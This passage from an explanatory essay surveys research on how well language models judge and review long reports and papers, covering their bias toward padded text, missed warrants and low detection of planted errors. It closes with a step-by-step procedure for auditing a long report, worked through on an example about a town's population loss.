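Zhao and colleagues also tested models as judges, counting a verdict as right only if the model chose the same report as the human majority in both orders of presentation. GPT-5 was right 63 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the source of the questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 62 to 68 percent. LogicJudge, a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, was right 73 to 75 percent of the time. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On questions from the Chinese site Zhihu, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74 to 42 percent with its reasoning mode on.

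To find out what influences these judges, the researchers altered 300 reports. Some alterations changed only the presentation, such as adding headings or labelling existing statements as "evidence". The most consistently effective alteration was padding the report with paraphrases that added no information. Judges often preferred the longer version, and even LogicJudge was vulnerable to padding. An auditor who asks a model to compare two reports should therefore be suspicious if it prefers the longer one.

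Other alterations damaged the logic, for instance by removing a warrant. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was more likely than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro to overlook missing warrants and weakened connections between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3 reconstructs the missing reasoning and then judges the repaired argument. A judge that did this with the town report would supply its unstated warrant and might not ask when people left. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the verdicts. An auditor can guard against this kind of repair by asking the model to quote the sentence that states each warrant, or to say that there is none.

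Scoring each report on its own avoids the problem of comparing two bad ones, but the scores are hard to interpret. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* describes a model that scored reports from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insight and overall quality. Its scores differed from the average of three experts' scores by 0.72 points on average, even though the researchers had refined its instructions on the same 120 reports. The average overall scores of four commercial systems ranged from 2.93 to 3.54. Averages over many reports can be more reliable than a single score, but the score for one report could easily be off by more than the gap between the best and worst of these systems.

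A model may also rank texts as people do but score them by a different standard. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches of about 600 words, each rated by 15 people. The stronger models often ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to computer-generated speeches. A pass mark based on human ratings would therefore reject more speeches if one of these models did the scoring. The speeches were far shorter than a forty-page report, so a judge had fewer distant passages to compare.

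### Whether models find errors in long documents

A judge can prefer the right report without knowing what is wrong with the other one. Since 2025, several research groups have tested models more directly by planting errors in scientific papers and checking whether the models report them.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) compared automatic reviews of papers with and without a flaw in the reasoning that connected results, interpretations and claims. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers from the same dataset, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. An error counted as found if the system mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The ProReviewer system, which uses a small model trained to investigate evidence, found 27 percent of the errors,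 and the six other systems found between 2 and 21 percent. They all ran on models from the Qwen family, so the leading commercial models might do better.

*FLAWS* (2025) tested whether models could locate 713 errors planted in papers. Each error invalidated a main claim of its paper, and a model could name up to ten passages where it might be. GPT-5 did best, and its ten guesses included the error 39.1 percent of the time.

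The newest results are much better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, a reviewing system called Skepthical found about 71 percent of the errors, the best single model about 62 percent, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer 40.7 percent. Skepthical and structured versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest errors. The weakest systems, which used open-weight models, missed over 95 percent of even the blatant ones.

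The best systems found a larger share of planted errors than the medical reviewers did, but the papers and errors were different. These percentages also don't count false alarms. A system that lists fifty objections to every paper may find most of the errors and still leave the auditor with a lot of objections to check.

An average over all types of error may also hide poor results for faults that involve distant passages. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) separates some of these types and includes errors that require a reader to understand a whole paragraph or paper, such as circular reasoning, reversed causality and misinterpreted results. A system called OpenAIReview did best in every category. Test designers can also plant faults that a reviewer can detect only by reading two documents. For *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a model edited papers so that what they said about a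 cited source no longer matched the source.

Contradictions within one document were especially hard for older models to detect. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) reports accuracies from 0.6 to 45.6 percent on these, depending on the model and the instructions. All the models did better on contradictions between two documents. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models notice plot holes, where a story contradicts a fact it has already established. It reports critical gaps in their understanding of narratives and notes that finding plot holes often takes knowledge the story doesn't state. This applies to histories too, since a reader needs to know that an event nobody expects can't make people leave a town before it happens.

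Since results were better for two documents, it may help to give a model two sections of a report at a time. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* uses this approach to find repetition, because judges that read the whole report often missed it. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the report's length, so the paper checks at most 30 pairs per report.

### A procedure for full reading

This evidence supports reading the whole text with specific questions in mind, rather than reading it through and hoping to notice faults. The table describes a procedure and applies it to the town report.

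| Step | Result for the town report | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| State the conclusion | The closure in March 1994 caused most of the population loss | Reasonable but untested |
| Map its support | The conclusion needs most residents to have left after March 1994 | Partly tested |
| Compare distant passages | 7,000 of the 8,000 had left by 1990 | Partly tested |
| List what should be present but is missing | Yearly population counts, earlier layoffs, changes at other employers | Reasonable but untested |
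| Record a verdict | The claims are accurate, but they don't support the conclusion, which is false | Reasonable but untested |

The auditor should state the conclusion in one sentence, including anything readers will infer that the text doesn't say. A vague sentence such as "the factory mattered to the town" is no use, because almost any evidence is compatible with it.

To map the support, the auditor asks what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold, then looks for the page that establishes each requirement. ReportLogic provides indirect evidence for this step, since its annotators agreed more when they had specific questions to answer about the reports. In Ought's experiment, judges often passed false claims without noticing that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is a reason to write down the requirements before looking at the evidence. Neither experiment tested whether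 mapping the support helps someone reading a long report.

To make the comparison, the auditor can copy every date into a timeline, every figure into a table with its denominator, and every definition into a list. A timeline of the town report would put the 1990 census count just before the factory's closure and make the fault obvious. The low agreement on internal consistency and the psychological research suggest that readers need this help. The best evidence that it works is that models did better in an earlier experiment when researchers wrote out how the relevant facts fitted together. A model can also help compile the lists. If it is asked to return the exact sentences that conflict, as in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, a person can check each objection in seconds. But a model's failure to find a contradiction is weak evidence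 that there is none. On MontageLie's reordered summaries, even the best judge that read the whole text did only somewhat better than guessing.

The auditor should start the list of missing evidence right after stating the conclusion, before the text can influence what seems relevant. For the town, an auditor who asks what else could make people leave will probably think of other employers, house prices and new roads. The auditor then crosses off whatever the report discusses. An omission isn't necessarily a fault, but it needs a reason. Making the list is probably the least reliable step, because it depends on what the auditor knows. The *BMJ* reviewers' trouble with the context of studies suggests that even specialists need help with it, for example from a second person who writes a list without seeing the first.

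Reading the whole text often takes less time than people expect. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* examined deep research reports whose average length ranged from about 1,200 to 9,200 tokens, depending on the system. The longest average is roughly 7,000 words, which most people can read in half an hour. But OpenAI's reports averaged 109 links between a claim and a source, and checking them all at five minutes each would take about nine hours. For a report of this size, an auditor can read the whole text, then check every source behind a critical step and a random sample of the others.

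Even one careful reading of a 500-page safety case takes days. Several people can divide it by chapter, but they should combine their dates, figures and definitions into shared lists. Otherwise nobody will compare the numbers in one person's chapter with those in another's.

The auditor should judge separately whether the claims are true, whether they support the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is true, because the answers can differ. In its reviews, METR often agreed with a conclusion but found serious problems in the reasoning behind it. The auditor should also record which pages the verdict depends on, which sources nobody checked, and what evidence would change the verdict. Then, if new census figures for 1993 turn up, the next reader can go straight to the claim about when people left.
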